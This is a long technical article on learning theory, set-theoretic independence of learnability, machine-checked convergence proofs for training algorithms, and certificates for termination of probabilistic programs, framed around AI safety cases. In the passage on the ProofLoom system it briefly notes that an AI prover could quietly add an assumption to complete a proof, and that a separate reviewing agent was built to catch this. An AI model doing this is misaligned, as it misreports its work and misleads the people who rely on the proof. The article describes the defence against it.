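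A class is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if some learner achieves every ε and δ with a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution. According to the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

The theorem has a side condition that textbooks often skip. Its proof involves the event that at least one hypothesis does well on one sample and badly on a second. With uncountably many hypotheses, this event may be non-measurable, meaning it has no well-defined probability.

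In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) show that the condition matters. They build a growing chain of subsets of the interval [0,1], each with probability zero, whose union is contained only in events of probability one. The correct label is "yes" everywhere. When all the examples lie in the union, their learner returns the first set in the chain that contains them. It therefore agrees with every example but mislabels a new point with probability one. However many examples it gets, no event of probability below one contains all the samples on which it fails.

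Earlier constructions of this kind assumed the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers, but the construction by Campos and colleagues needs only ZFC. Some other learner may still succeed on their class. Pestov, in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011), proved that finite VC dimension always guarantees a successful learner, without any measurability condition, but his proof needed Martin's axiom, which is also independent of ZFC.

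The problem has a simple solution for the classes engineers use. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, proves that the event in question has a probability whenever the label is a jointly measurable function of the parameters and the input, a condition that neural networks with real weights satisfy.

Gupta checked the main results in Lean, which rejects any proof that skips a side condition. His *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, which contains 354 theorems in 21,522 lines, also includes a Lean proof of the fundamental theorem. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) formalizes bounds that depend on how well a class can fit random signs. The project took more than two years, and the team wrote most of the proofs by hand. The paper also lists earlier work, including a 2019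 Rocq proof of the 1/ε² bound for finite classes, which its developers applied to small neural networks.

Zhang, Lee and Liu planned the proofs in *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean library covering much of the probability theory behind such bounds, and AI agents wrote them. Some new research also comes with Lean proofs. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) includes them for most of its own results, but not for those it borrows. Still, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) counts only "a few results" of the field as formalized. Because Lean is as strong as ZFC∞, a Lean proof alone shows little about which axioms a theorem needs.

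### Estimating the maximum

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, study a more general task. For example, a website has a stock of advertisements, each of which interests some set of visitors. The owner wants to show the one most likely to interest the next visitor, but has only a sample of past visitors to go on. In general, the learner is given a family of sets and a sample from an unknown distribution P, and must choose a set in the family whose probability under P is close to the maximum. They call this task EMX, for "estimating the maximum".

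In the example, the family consists of all finite subsets of [0,1]. Suppose P is concentrated on finitely many points, so that some finite set has probability 1. In a modest version of the task, the learner must return a finite set whose probability under P is above 2/3, and must succeed at least two times out of three. The same number of examples, fixed in advance, must suffice for every such P.

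On the whole numbers, three examples are enough, even if P is spread evenly over a million points and the learner has to name hundreds of thousands it has never seen. The learner returns every number from 0 up to the largest example. Let t be the smallest number with less than 1/3 of the probability above it. The learner can fail only if all three examples fall below t, which happens with probability at most (2/3)³ = 8/27. The same method works for the fractions between 0 and 1, because one can arrange them in a list, but it does not extend to the real numbers, because no list contains them all.

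### From learners to the size of the continuum

The next step turns the task into a compression problem. A compression scheme from m + 1 points to m assigns a finite set η(S) to each set S of m points. Any m + 1 points must include one that can be dropped because η of the remaining m contains it. The whole numbers have a scheme from 2 points to 1, which keeps the larger number n and sets η(n) = {0, 1, …, n}.

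A learner yields a scheme. Suppose the learner succeeds with d examples, and let m be 3d/2, rounded up. Let η(S) contain S and every point that the learner could return from d examples in S. Every set of m + 1 points then has a point to drop. Otherwise, for some such set, the learner could never return a point of the set that was not among its examples. If P were spread evenly over that set, the learner's answer would have probability at most d/(m + 1), which is less than 2/3, so it would always fail.

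A scheme also yields a learner. Repeated compression reduces any finite number of points to m, and the learner returns every point it can reconstruct from m or fewer of its n examples. Suppose we compress the n examples and a new point together. If the new point is not among the m that remain, the learner can reconstruct it from them. The learner therefore misses the new point only if it is among those m, which by symmetry has probability at most m/(n + 1). This bound shrinks as n grows.

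Whether a scheme exists depends only on how many points there are. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next infinite size, then ℵ₂, and so on. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that [0,1] has size ℵ₁.

If [0,1] has size ℵ₁, a scheme from 3 points to 2 exists. The axiom of choice supplies an ordering of [0,1] in which each point has only countably many predecessors, and a numbered list of those predecessors for each point. Given three points, let x be the last in the ordering, so the other two are on x's list. The scheme keeps x and whichever of the two is further down the list. The kept points determine a finite set, the part of x's list down to the second kept point, and this set contains the dropped point. The same rule compresses any finite set to two points, and the resulting learner needs only 17 examples. More generally, if [0,1] has size ℵₖ, the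 scheme keeps k + 1 points.

Larger sets require more points. Suppose an uncountable set X had a scheme from 2 points to 1. Choose a countably infinite subset Y of X. The finite sets η(y), for all y in Y, together contain only countably many points, so some x in X is in none of them. When the scheme compresses x together with any y in Y, it must keep x, because η(y) does not contain x. It therefore drops y, so η(x) must contain y. This holds for every y in Y, which is impossible because Y is infinite and η(x) is finite. Repeating the argument shows that a set has a scheme from k + 2 points to k + 1 only if its size is at most ℵₖ.

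So a learner for the finite subsets of [0,1] exists exactly when the size of [0,1] is ℵₖ for some finite k. Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, under which k = 1. Using forcing, which Paul Cohen introduced in 1963, one can build models of ZFC in which [0,1] is larger than every ℵₖ with finite k. ZFC therefore neither proves nor refutes that a learner exists.

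### Learners that no program can run

The 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that presented the theorem described learnability as "undecidable" in its title. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent" and reserves "undecidable" for questions that no Turing machine can answer. Learnability can also be undecidable in Taylor's sense. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a class has finite VC dimension.

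A more serious objection is that the theorem allows the learner to be any function. The learner above depends on an ordering of [0,1] that exists by the axiom of choice but that nobody can describe explicitly. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, asked what happens if the functions must be reasonably well behaved.

If a scheme's choice of which of three points to drop varies continuously as the points move, it always drops the point in the same position, say the middle one. When the outer two points stay fixed and the middle one varies, infinitely many triples compress to the same pair, and no finite set can contain all the dropped points. Hart extends the argument to schemes of every size and to Borel functions, a far larger class that includes all continuous functions and their limits. ZFC therefore proves that no Borel learner exists. Hart thinks the original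 paper's title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible". A program that reads real numbers digit by digit computes a continuous function, so it cannot solve the task either, whatever the size of the continuum.

The task becomes trivial with digital data, because there are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1 and a learner can return all of them without seeing any examples. If the points are arbitrary fractions, three examples suffice, as above.

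Later independence results also depend on very large domains. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies learners that receive only positive examples and must return a hypothesis from the class being learned. It describes a class that a randomized learner can learn, but ZFC cannot settle whether a deterministic learner can. The class's domain has ℵ_ω points, more than any ℵₖ with finite k. For every smaller domain, including all countable ones, the paper proves in ZFC exactly which classes a deterministic learner can learn.

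Another response, computable PAC learning, requires the learner to be a program. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) traces this approach to work by Agarwal and colleagues in 2020. This requirement limits what can be learned. *On computable learning of continuous features* (Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues, 2021) describes a PAC learnable class that no program can learn if the program must return hypotheses from the class and compute in advance how many examples it needs.

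The restriction also changes the logical form of the guarantee. If the class is given as a computable list of hypotheses on the whole numbers, and the distributions have finitely many rational weights, then "This program learns this class, with this computable number of examples" is a Π₂ statement, because the program must always finish and its result must pass every one of an infinite series of finite checks. The statement does not involve arbitrary functions on the real numbers.

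### Why the continuum hypothesis cannot affect a program

The continuum hypothesis has no bearing on guarantees of this form. Gödel defined the constructible universe, L, to show that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis. L is built in stages, each adding only the sets definable from what is already there. ZFC proves that each of its own axioms holds in L, and that the continuum hypothesis does too. L also has the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets, with the same addition and multiplication.

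Suppose ZFC and the continuum hypothesis together prove an arithmetical statement φ, one that quantifies only over whole numbers.

1. Every axiom in the proof holds in L, so φ holds in L, and ZFC can prove this.
2. Since φ concerns only whole numbers, and L has the same ones, φ holds in L exactly when it is true.
3. ZFC therefore proves φ without the continuum hypothesis.

ZFC with the continuum hypothesis proves no arithmetical statements that ZFC alone cannot prove. Adding the negation of the hypothesis yields no new arithmetical theorems either, because Cohen's method adds new sets of whole numbers but no new whole numbers. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra use two models related by Cohen's method. A deterministic learner for their class exists in only one of the models, yet both models agree on every arithmetical statement.

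Joseph Shoenfield extended the second step in 1961. His absoluteness theorem covers statements that begin "for every set of whole numbers there is a set of whole numbers such that" and then quantify only over whole numbers. This includes all Π¹₁ statements, such as the claim that a program halts whatever its scheduler does. The theorem does not cover the claim that an EMX learner exists, because that claim is about arbitrary functions on the real numbers.

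If someone uses the continuum hypothesis to prove that a program never does X, a mechanical translation turns the proof into one in ZFC. If ZFC cannot settle whether a program is safe, neither the continuum hypothesis nor its negation will help settle it. However, axioms that increase consistency strength, such as those that ZFC∞ adds to ZFC, do yield new Π₁ theorems, and some programs behave in ways that depend on such statements.

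## Proving that training converges

The sample bounds of learning theory assume that the learner finds a rule that fits its examples. Training has to find that rule, usually by adjusting the parameters slightly after each randomly chosen example. The classic guarantee for such a procedure is that its parameters converge to a solution with probability one. Mathematicians have proved this for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, though under conditions that large networks seldom meet. They have also proved it for Q-learning and temporal-difference (TD) learning, two methods for learning from rewards.

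Convergence proofs take limits of real numbers and use measure theory, which goes beyond elementary arithmetic (EA), but Peano arithmetic (PA) is enough. The larger problem is that convergence alone guarantees nothing about a model whose training stops after finitely many steps.

The simplest example learns an average. Measurements ξ₀, ξ₁, … arrive independently, with an unknown mean θ and variance σ², and the estimate w moves part of the way towards each one:

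wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + aₙ(ξₙ − wₙ).

This is stochastic gradient descent on the squared error. With step sizes aₙ = 1/(n + 1), wₙ is the average of the first n measurements.

### The Robbins–Siegmund theorem

Many convergence proofs rely on a theorem that Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published in 1971. Let Xₙ, Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ be nonnegative random quantities with finite means, whose values are fixed by what has happened up to step n. Write Fₙ for that history. Suppose that, with probability one, the Aₙ and the Cₙ have finite sums and

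E[Xₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] ≤ (1 + Aₙ)Xₙ − Bₙ + Cₙ.

Then, with probability one, Xₙ converges and the Bₙ have a finite sum. Usually Xₙ measures the error, Bₙ is the expected progress, and Aₙ and Cₙ are disturbances. Without the disturbances Xₙ would be a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present one. (Supermartingales also serve to prove that probabilistic programs terminate.)

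For the average, let Xₙ = (wₙ − θ)². Multiplying out gives

E[Xₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] = (1 − aₙ)²Xₙ + aₙ²σ² = (1 + aₙ²)Xₙ − 2aₙXₙ + aₙ²σ².

So Aₙ is aₙ², Bₙ is 2aₙXₙ and Cₙ is aₙ²σ². The squares 1/(n + 1)² have a finite sum, so the theorem implies that Xₙ converges and that the products aₙXₙ have a finite sum. The step sizes 1/(n + 1) have an infinite sum, so if Xₙ had a positive limit, the products would have an infinite sum too. The limit is therefore 0, and wₙ converges to θ.

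*A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (Neri and Powell, 2024) goes through the standard proof. Dividing Xₙ by the product of the factors 1 + Aᵢ removes the first disturbance, and subtracting the accumulated second disturbance leaves a supermartingale. The supermartingale may become negative, so one stops it when the accumulated disturbance exceeds some level x, which keeps it above −x. Doob's convergence theorem for supermartingales then applies to the stopped process, and letting x grow extends the result to almost every run.

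Doob's theorem is proved by counting how often a nonnegative supermartingale rises from below a to above b. The expected number of such rises is at most a/(b − a). A bounded sequence that does not converge must cross between some pair of rational levels infinitely often, and by this bound, that happens with probability zero.

### Machine-checked convergence proofs

In Q-learning the agent keeps a table q with an entry for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking a in s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates the entry:

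q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + αₜ(r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)).

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning's table of value estimates converges with probability one to the optimal values. It also proves that TD learning, which estimates the value of a given policy, converges to its fixed point when the estimate is a linear function of independent features.

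The theorems assume finitely many states. For Q-learning, the agent must also follow a fixed policy while it learns. Under that policy, it must be able to reach every state-action pair from every other, and the sequence of pairs must be aperiodic. The step sizes are 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1, and Zhang calls the lower limit an artifact of the proof technique. The Q-learning theorem does not cover neural networks or agents that act on what they have learned so far. Zhang expects algorithms with a changing policy to require major changes to the framework.

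The proof uses a special case of Robbins–Siegmund in which the expected error at the next step is at most (1 − Tₙ)Xₙ + CTₙ², where Xₙ is the current error, Tₙ is the step size and C is a constant. On average, a Q-learning update shrinks the largest error in the table by a factor γ′, but the largest error is not a smooth function of the entries. Zhang replaces it with the p-norm, the pth root of the sum of the pth powers, which approaches the largest error as p grows. The argument works when p is large enough that γ′N^(1/p) is below 1, where N is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 pairs that the agent visits equally often and γ = 0.9, γ′ is 0.999 and p must be at least 4,603.

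Nothing here is logically deep, but one formula about conditional expectation that people find obvious took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project. Formalization is worth the trouble because published convergence proofs are often wrong. Zhang mentions a peer-reviewed paper on actor-critic algorithms whose erratum withdraws a major result, and a well-known textbook whose first edition had a major gap.

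Zhang thought in November 2025 that language models could not do such a project alone, but by September 2026 they could. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a fully automated system that formalized 33 algorithms from stochastic optimization in 490,693 lines of Lean. The system also found 28 errors, gaps and mismatches in the published sources, including a counterexample to a textbook corollary.

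A typical gap arises when a textbook assumes that the noise in a gradient averages to zero at every fixed x, but its proof needs this at the current iterate xₜ, which is itself random. The step is valid only if the new sample is independent of the samples that produced xₜ, and the formal model has to include that assumption. An AI system could also complete a difficult proof by quietly adding an assumption, so Wang and colleagues have a separate reviewing agent compare each change with the source. On 43 recorded obstacles, removing the reviewer raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six.

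### Specker's sequence and the strength of limits

Lean's axioms are far stronger than these theorems need. The first step that goes beyond computable mathematics is the monotone convergence theorem, that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. Harvey Friedman showed in 1975 that this theorem is equivalent to the axiom of ACA₀ over the base theory RCA₀.

Ernst Specker constructed a sequence in 1949 that shows why. A version close to the one in nLab's *Specker sequence* lists all programs as P₁, P₂, … and defines sₙ as the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over those i up to n for which Pᵢ halts within n steps. A computer can calculate every sₙ exactly. The sequence never decreases and never exceeds 1, so it has a limit s.

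No program can compute s to arbitrary accuracy, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether Pᵢ halts, we would use it to find an n of at least i with s − sₙ < 2⁻ⁱ. If Pᵢ halted only after step n, the sum would grow by at least 2⁻ⁱ after that step and exceed s, which is impossible. So Pᵢ halts only if it halts within n steps, and we can check that by running Pᵢ for n steps.

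All the axioms of RCA₀ remain true if only computable sets exist. Specker's sequence then has no limit, so RCA₀ cannot prove the monotone convergence theorem. If we add the theorem to RCA₀, the limit exists, and by the argument above, so does the set of programs that halt. Repeating the argument for programs that can consult sets already obtained shows that every arithmetically definable set exists, which is the axiom of ACA₀.

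The Robbins–Siegmund theorem includes this case. If Xₙ = 1 − sₙ, with no randomness or disturbances, the theorem implies that Specker's sequence has a limit. Any extension of RCA₀ that proves the theorem in this form therefore also proves the axiom of ACA₀.

### Measure theory and martingales

The most basic facts of measure theory need less than ACA₀, though probability could require more because it deals with complicated sets of outcomes. If only computable real numbers existed, intervals whose lengths sum to less than 1 could cover all of [0,1]. Weak weak König's lemma is the axiom that rules this out. It states that a binary tree has an infinite path if the fraction of length-n binary sequences in the tree stays above some positive number as n grows. Its strength lies strictly between RCA₀ and WKL₀.

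Avigad, Dean and Rute (2011), in *Algorithmic randomness, reverse mathematics, and the dominated convergence theorem*, show that the axiom needed to prove the dominated convergence theorem depends on how the theorem is stated. The theorem lets one exchange a limit and an integral when a single integrable function bounds every function in the sequence. If it also asserts that the limit function exists, it is equivalent to the axiom of ACA₀, because the functions could be constants that form a sequence like Specker's. If the limit function is given in advance, a strictly weaker axiom is enough.

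*On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory*, a 2018 survey, lists many other results at the level of ACA₀, including the mean and pointwise ergodic theorems, which concern long-run averages. It places one general theorem, that Borel sets are regular, in ATR₀. Convergence proofs do not need ATR₀, because the set of runs on which a sequence converges is at the third level of the Borel hierarchy, and ACA₀ proves that sets at every finite level have a measure.

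ACA₀ also proves Doob's theorem for a training process that draws one of finitely many outcomes at each step. Conditional expectations are then finite averages, induction gives the bound on crossings over the first N steps, and ACA₀ proves that the limits exist. *Using almost-everywhere theorems from analysis to study randomness*, a 2014 paper, restates the known result that a computable martingale (a fair betting game) converges on every computably random sequence of coin tosses. So in any run where it fails to converge, some computable betting strategy could win without limit by betting on the tosses.

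### Why a limit is not enough

*A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (Neri, Oliva and Pischke, 2026) restates convergence with probability one without mentioning a limit. For every ε and λ above 0, there must be an N such that, with probability greater than 1 − λ, no two values after step N differ by more than ε. If the process uses rational numbers and has finitely many outcomes per step, a computer can calculate the probability of any event in the first M steps. The claim then has the form "for all ε and λ there is an N such that for all M, a computable check succeeds", which logicians call a Π₃ statement.

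This is a statement about whole numbers, even though its usual proof uses real numbers and infinite runs. ACA₀ is conservative over PA for such statements, so if ACA₀ proves that a training procedure of this kind converges, PA proves it too.

However, no finite record of training could contradict the theorem. Whether a sequence converges does not depend on its first 10¹⁰⁰ terms, and engineers deploy a model after far fewer steps. A safety case needs a rate, a formula that gives N for each ε and λ. With this formula, the claim becomes a Π₁ statement.

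The average has such a rate. Induction on n shows that, with step sizes 1/(n + 1), its expected squared error after n steps is exactly σ²/n. If σ² = 1, the probability that wₙ is off by 0.1 or more is at most 100/n, which is 1% after 10,000 measurements. This bound applies to each step separately. An inequality of Hájek and Rényi shows that 20,000 measurements are enough to keep the probability that the error reaches 0.1 at any step from then on to at most 1%. If the measurements take finitely many rational values, EA can prove the bound for a single step.

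In general, there is no computable rate of convergence. Neri and Powell point out that the Robbins–Siegmund theorem contains Doob's theorem, in which convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Pischke and Powell (2026) explain in *Convergence guarantees for stochastic algorithms solving non-unique problems in metric spaces* that, even without randomness, Specker sequences rule out computable rates for a broad class of optimization methods. A stronger theory would not help, because no computable formula gives the number of steps needed to stay within a given error.

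### Metastability

Metastability, a notion Terence Tao named, is a weaker requirement than a rate of convergence. A sequence is metastable if for every ε > 0 and every function g there is an n such that all terms from n to n + g(n) differ by less than ε. The function g determines how long the sequence has to stay stable.

Metastability is equivalent to convergence. If a sequence does not converge, then for some ε it changes by at least ε somewhere after every n, and a g that always reaches far enough to include that change leaves no suitable n. A metastability bound is a function Φ(ε, g) such that some n up to Φ(ε, g) has the required stable stretch. Such a bound is often computable even when convergence has no computable bound.

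Take any nondecreasing sequence in [0,1], with ε = 0.1 and g(n) = n + 1. Starting from n = 0, each stretch runs from n to 2n + 1, where the next one begins. The first eleven stretches begin at

0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511 and 1,023.

If the sequence rose by at least 0.1 on each of these 11 stretches, it would rise by at least 1.1 in total, which is impossible in [0,1]. So at least one of the stretches is stable, and the first stable stretch starts no later than step 1,023. This bound cannot be improved, because a sequence that jumps by 0.1 at steps 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 1,023 has no stable stretch that starts earlier.

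The bound holds even for Specker's sequence, whose limit nobody can compute. It does not show that the sequence is close to its limit during the stable stretch, since a sequence could stay at 0 for a billion steps and then jump to 1. The bound also depends heavily on g. For a stable stretch of 1,000 steps, g(n) = 1,000 gives a bound of 10,000, and for a stretch of a million steps the bound is 10 million.

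### Extracting bounds from proofs

Proof mining is the systematic search for such numbers in proofs that do not state them. Ulrich Kohlenbach developed it in the 1990s from Georg Kreisel's idea of "unwinding" proofs, and it has since produced hundreds of results. General theorems describe which kinds of proof yield a computable bound. Neri, Oliva and Pischke extended these theorems to statements that hold with probability one. The resulting bounds do not depend on the underlying probability space, and they hold even if probabilities add up only over finitely many events. The usual axiom extending this to infinitely many events can help in finding a proof without affecting the bound.

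Neri and Powell applied the method to the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. They start with a bound for nonnegative supermartingales that comes from their earlier framework in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024). If the expected starting value is below K, with K > 1, take any series of successive stretches of time and let

φ(λ, ε) = c(K/(λε))², with c at most 200.

Then, for at least one of the stretches numbered from 0 to φ, the probability that the process varies by ε or more is less than λ. In the full theorem, K/(λε) also includes bounds on the two disturbances, and the constant changes.

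With K = 2, c = 200 and ε = λ = 0.1, φ is 8 million, so the bound for stretches of 1,000 steps is 8 billion steps. If each stretch has to last as long as all the training before it, as with g(n) = n + 1, the bound has about 2.4 million digits, which is mathematically valid but too large to be of use in a safety case.

More assumptions about the problem give better bounds. Suppose the step sizes are constant, fixed numbers bound the disturbances, and whenever the error is at least ε, the expected progress is at least δ(ε) per unit of step size. Neri and Powell show that, with probability above 1 − λ, the error falls below ε at least once within d/(λδ(ε)) steps, where d is a constant one can calculate. The guarantee applies to some model reached during training, which may not be the last one.

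A guarantee about the final model needs a full rate of convergence. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) gives explicit rates, both for the average error and with probability one, for cases of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem that are common in stochastic approximation. Pischke and Powell's later theorem also covers problems with many solutions. It mainly requires a function τ such that an average loss below τ(ε) implies an average distance below ε from the nearest solution. Without such a function, a tiny loss could still occur far from any solution. The rate is computable if τ and the other inputs are.

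Other work improves parts of the method. *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026) replaces Neri and Powell's bound on stretches with a simpler bound on how often the process fluctuates. *Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns* (2026) derives convergence rates for random processes in which each draw from an urn changes its contents.

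For Q-learning and TD learning with independent samples, a short argument gives a convergence rate. Taking expectations in Zhang's inequality produces a recursion for the average error that a computer can evaluate step by step. As of 2025, Zhang had not formalized any rates. Lean proofs accompany the results of *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) on convergence rates that hold at all times simultaneously for smooth convex problems. These results don't apply to training a large neural network, which is a nonconvex problem whatever axioms are used.

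### Feferman's thesis

Convergence theorems fit a broader conjecture by the logician Solomon Feferman. In *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems* (1997), he conjectured that all or almost all the mathematics used in science can be carried out in a theory he called W. W can express statements about real numbers, functions and spaces of functions, yet it is conservative over PA. Feferman had checked the conjecture against standard textbooks on functional analysis, up to the spectral theory of bounded operators on separable Hilbert spaces, which is part of the mathematics behind quantum mechanics.

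The main objection is that some physical theories seem to need more than W. Feferman discussed a treatment of systems with infinitely many degrees of freedom that uses non-separable spaces, and a proposed interpretation of quantum mechanics that uses non-measurable sets. W cannot prove that non-measurable sets exist, and nobody has found a way to treat non-separable spaces in it. Feferman replied that both proposals were controversial among physicists and philosophers, and that an applied mathematician he consulted could think of no compelling physical case for either. He admitted that nobody knows what science will need in future. His thesis therefore generalizes from the mathematics now in use, and a single well-confirmed theory that needs more than W could refute it.

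Hilary Putnam's criticism was more philosophical and came from his scientific realism. A realist who believes a physical theory also believes in the real numbers it describes, whether or not PA can prove the theory's numerical predictions. That dispute matters less for a safety case, which relies on the numerical conclusions.

Others think science needs less than PA. A reply to Feferman in the online discussion *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* suggests replacing PA with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), and Feferman agreed that theories conservative over PRA cover much of the same analysis. These theories cannot prove the monotone convergence theorem, since it implies the axiom of ACA₀, but a training guarantee with an explicit convergence rate may not need the theorem.

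## Probabilistic programs that need infinite ordinals

Supermartingales, which are used to prove that training converges, can also be used to prove that probabilistic programs stop. These programs make random choices as they run, as simulators and network protocols do. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have called for verified programs of this kind in AI safety. The scheduler makes other choices, such as which process runs next, and a guarantee has to hold whatever the scheduler chooses.

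Engineers usually want such a program to have a finite expected running time whatever the scheduler does. This is a Π¹₁ property. It is much harder to prove in general than termination with probability one, and proofs can require ordinals far beyond ε₀.

### Three kinds of termination

- A program *terminates with probability one* if, under every scheduler, the probability that it runs forever is 0.
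- It has *finite expected running time* if, under every scheduler, the average number of steps is finite.
- It has *bounded expected running time* if a single number bounds that average for all schedulers.

Each property implies the one before it. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, use two short programs to show that no two of them are the same. One is the symmetric random walk:

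```
x := 1
while x ≠ 0:
    with probability 1/2, x := x + 1; otherwise x := x − 1
```

Let p be the probability that the walk ever reaches 0 from 1. The first step leads either to 0 or to 2, and from 2 the walk has to come down one level twice. So p = 1/2 + p²/2, whose only solution is p = 1, and the walk terminates with probability one. If the expected number of steps from 1 to 0 were finite, say E, the same reasoning would give E = 1 + (1/2)·2E = 1 + E, which is impossible, so the expected running time is infinite.

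The other program has a scheduler:

```
x := 0; y := 0; z := 1
while x = 0 and y = 0:
    the scheduler sets y to 0 or 1
    a fair coin sets x to 0 or 1
    z := 4 · z
while x = 0 and z > 0:
    z := z − 1
```

Suppose the scheduler sets y to 1 on pass k. The coin has given 0 every time with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and in that case the program counts down from 4ᵏ. The countdown therefore adds 2⁻ᵏ · 4ᵏ = 2ᵏ steps to the expected running time. If the scheduler never sets y to 1, the coin ends the loop after two passes on average and there is no countdown. The expected running time is finite in every case, but no single number bounds it, because the scheduler can choose any k. If the program added 1 to z instead of multiplying it by 4, the countdown would add (k + 1)/2ᵏ steps, which is never more than 1.

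The three properties have different logical forms. (A Σ₂ statement says that there is an x such that every y passes a computable check.)

| Property | Written out | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Terminates with probability one | For every ε there is a k such that, under every scheduler, the program stops within k steps with probability above 1 − ε | Π₂ |
| Finite expected running time | For every scheduler there is an n such that, for every m, the program runs for at most n of its first m steps on average | Π¹₁ |
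| Bounded expected running time | There is an n such that, for every m and every scheduler, the program runs for at most n of its first m steps on average | Σ₂ |

In the first and last rows, "every scheduler" adds no difficulty. A program makes only finitely many choices in k steps, each from finitely many options, so a computer can try every combination.

In the first row, a single k works for every scheduler, which is less obvious. If no k did, then for every k some sequence of early choices would keep the probability of stopping within k steps at 1 − ε or less. These sequences form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point, so the tree has an infinite path, essentially by the axiom of WKL₀. That path is a scheduler under which the program terminates with probability less than one.

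In the middle row, n can depend on the scheduler's entire infinite sequence of choices, so the quantifier over schedulers can't be removed. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that each property is complete for its class. In particular, a computer can translate any Π¹₁ statement into a program that has finite expected running time exactly when the statement is true.

### Certificates for termination with probability one

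The simplest certificate is a ranking supermartingale. This is a nonnegative real-valued function h of the program's state that falls by at least 1 on average at every step, whatever the scheduler chooses. The expected running time is then at most the initial value of h. Every program with bounded expected running time has such a function: the largest expected number of remaining steps over all schedulers. The random walk has none, because its expected running time is infinite.

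In *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024) use two functions instead, a supermartingale V and a distance U. Both are 0 once the program has stopped and positive before that.

- V never rises on average at a coin toss, and never rises at all at any other step.
- U is a whole number. It falls at every step without a coin toss, and has some chance of falling at every coin toss.
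- Among the states where V is at most r, U has an upper bound, and the chance that it falls has a positive lower bound. Both bounds may depend on r.

For the random walk, V = U = |x| satisfies all three conditions. These conditions imply that the program stops with probability 1. Let V₀ be the starting value of V. Since V is a nonnegative supermartingale, the probability that it ever exceeds r is at most V₀/r. As long as V stays at or below r, U is at most some H and falls with probability at least some positive ε at each step, so in every stretch of H steps the program stops with probability at least ε^H. Runs in which V never exceeds r therefore stop with probability 1. The probability of running forever is then at most V₀/r for every r, so it is 0.

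The walk on a two-dimensional grid also returns to its origin with probability one, but this was hard to prove with earlier proof rules. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana take U = |x| + |y| and V = √ln(1 + r), where r is the distance from the origin. This V works far from the origin but fails at the point (1, 1), where its average over the four neighbours, 0.958, exceeds its value, 0.939. The proof is easy to repair with the potential kernel, a standard function in random walk theory. This function is 0 at the origin and positive elsewhere, it grows without limit, and at every point except the origin it equals the average of its values at the neighbouring points.

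In *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2018), McIver, Morgan and colleagues proposed a similar rule that uses one function as both V and U. They suspected that the rule missed some terminating programs, but the 2024 paper proves that it does not.

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also prove that their own rule is "relatively complete". If a program terminates with probability one, formulas of arithmetic can define suitable functions V and U, and the conditions on them are true statements of arithmetic. They construct V by first numbering the reachable states. From any given state, the probability of ever reaching a state numbered n or higher shrinks to 0 as n grows, and V is a suitable sum of such probabilities.

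Relative completeness does not promise that any particular theory can prove the conditions, or that an algorithm can find the functions. For any theory T of the usual kind, consider this program:

```
n := 0
repeat forever:
    toss a fair coin; if it lands heads, stop
    n := n + 1
    if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, loop without tossing again
```

If T is consistent, the program stops after two tosses on average. If each pass counts as one step, setting V = U = 1 until the program stops gives a valid certificate. If T is inconsistent, the program has a positive chance of looping forever. If T could prove that the program terminates with probability one, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So T cannot prove that the bad loop is unreachable, even though the certificate is trivial.

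### Hercules and the Hydra

Even a short loop without coin flips can need an infinite ordinal. Suppose each pass either lowers x by 1, or lowers y by 1 and lets the scheduler reset x to any whole number. No whole number bounds the remaining passes in advance, but the ordinal ω·y + x decreases with every pass, so the loop must end. *Complexity Bounds for Ordinal-Based Termination* (2014) gives this rank for a similar loop.

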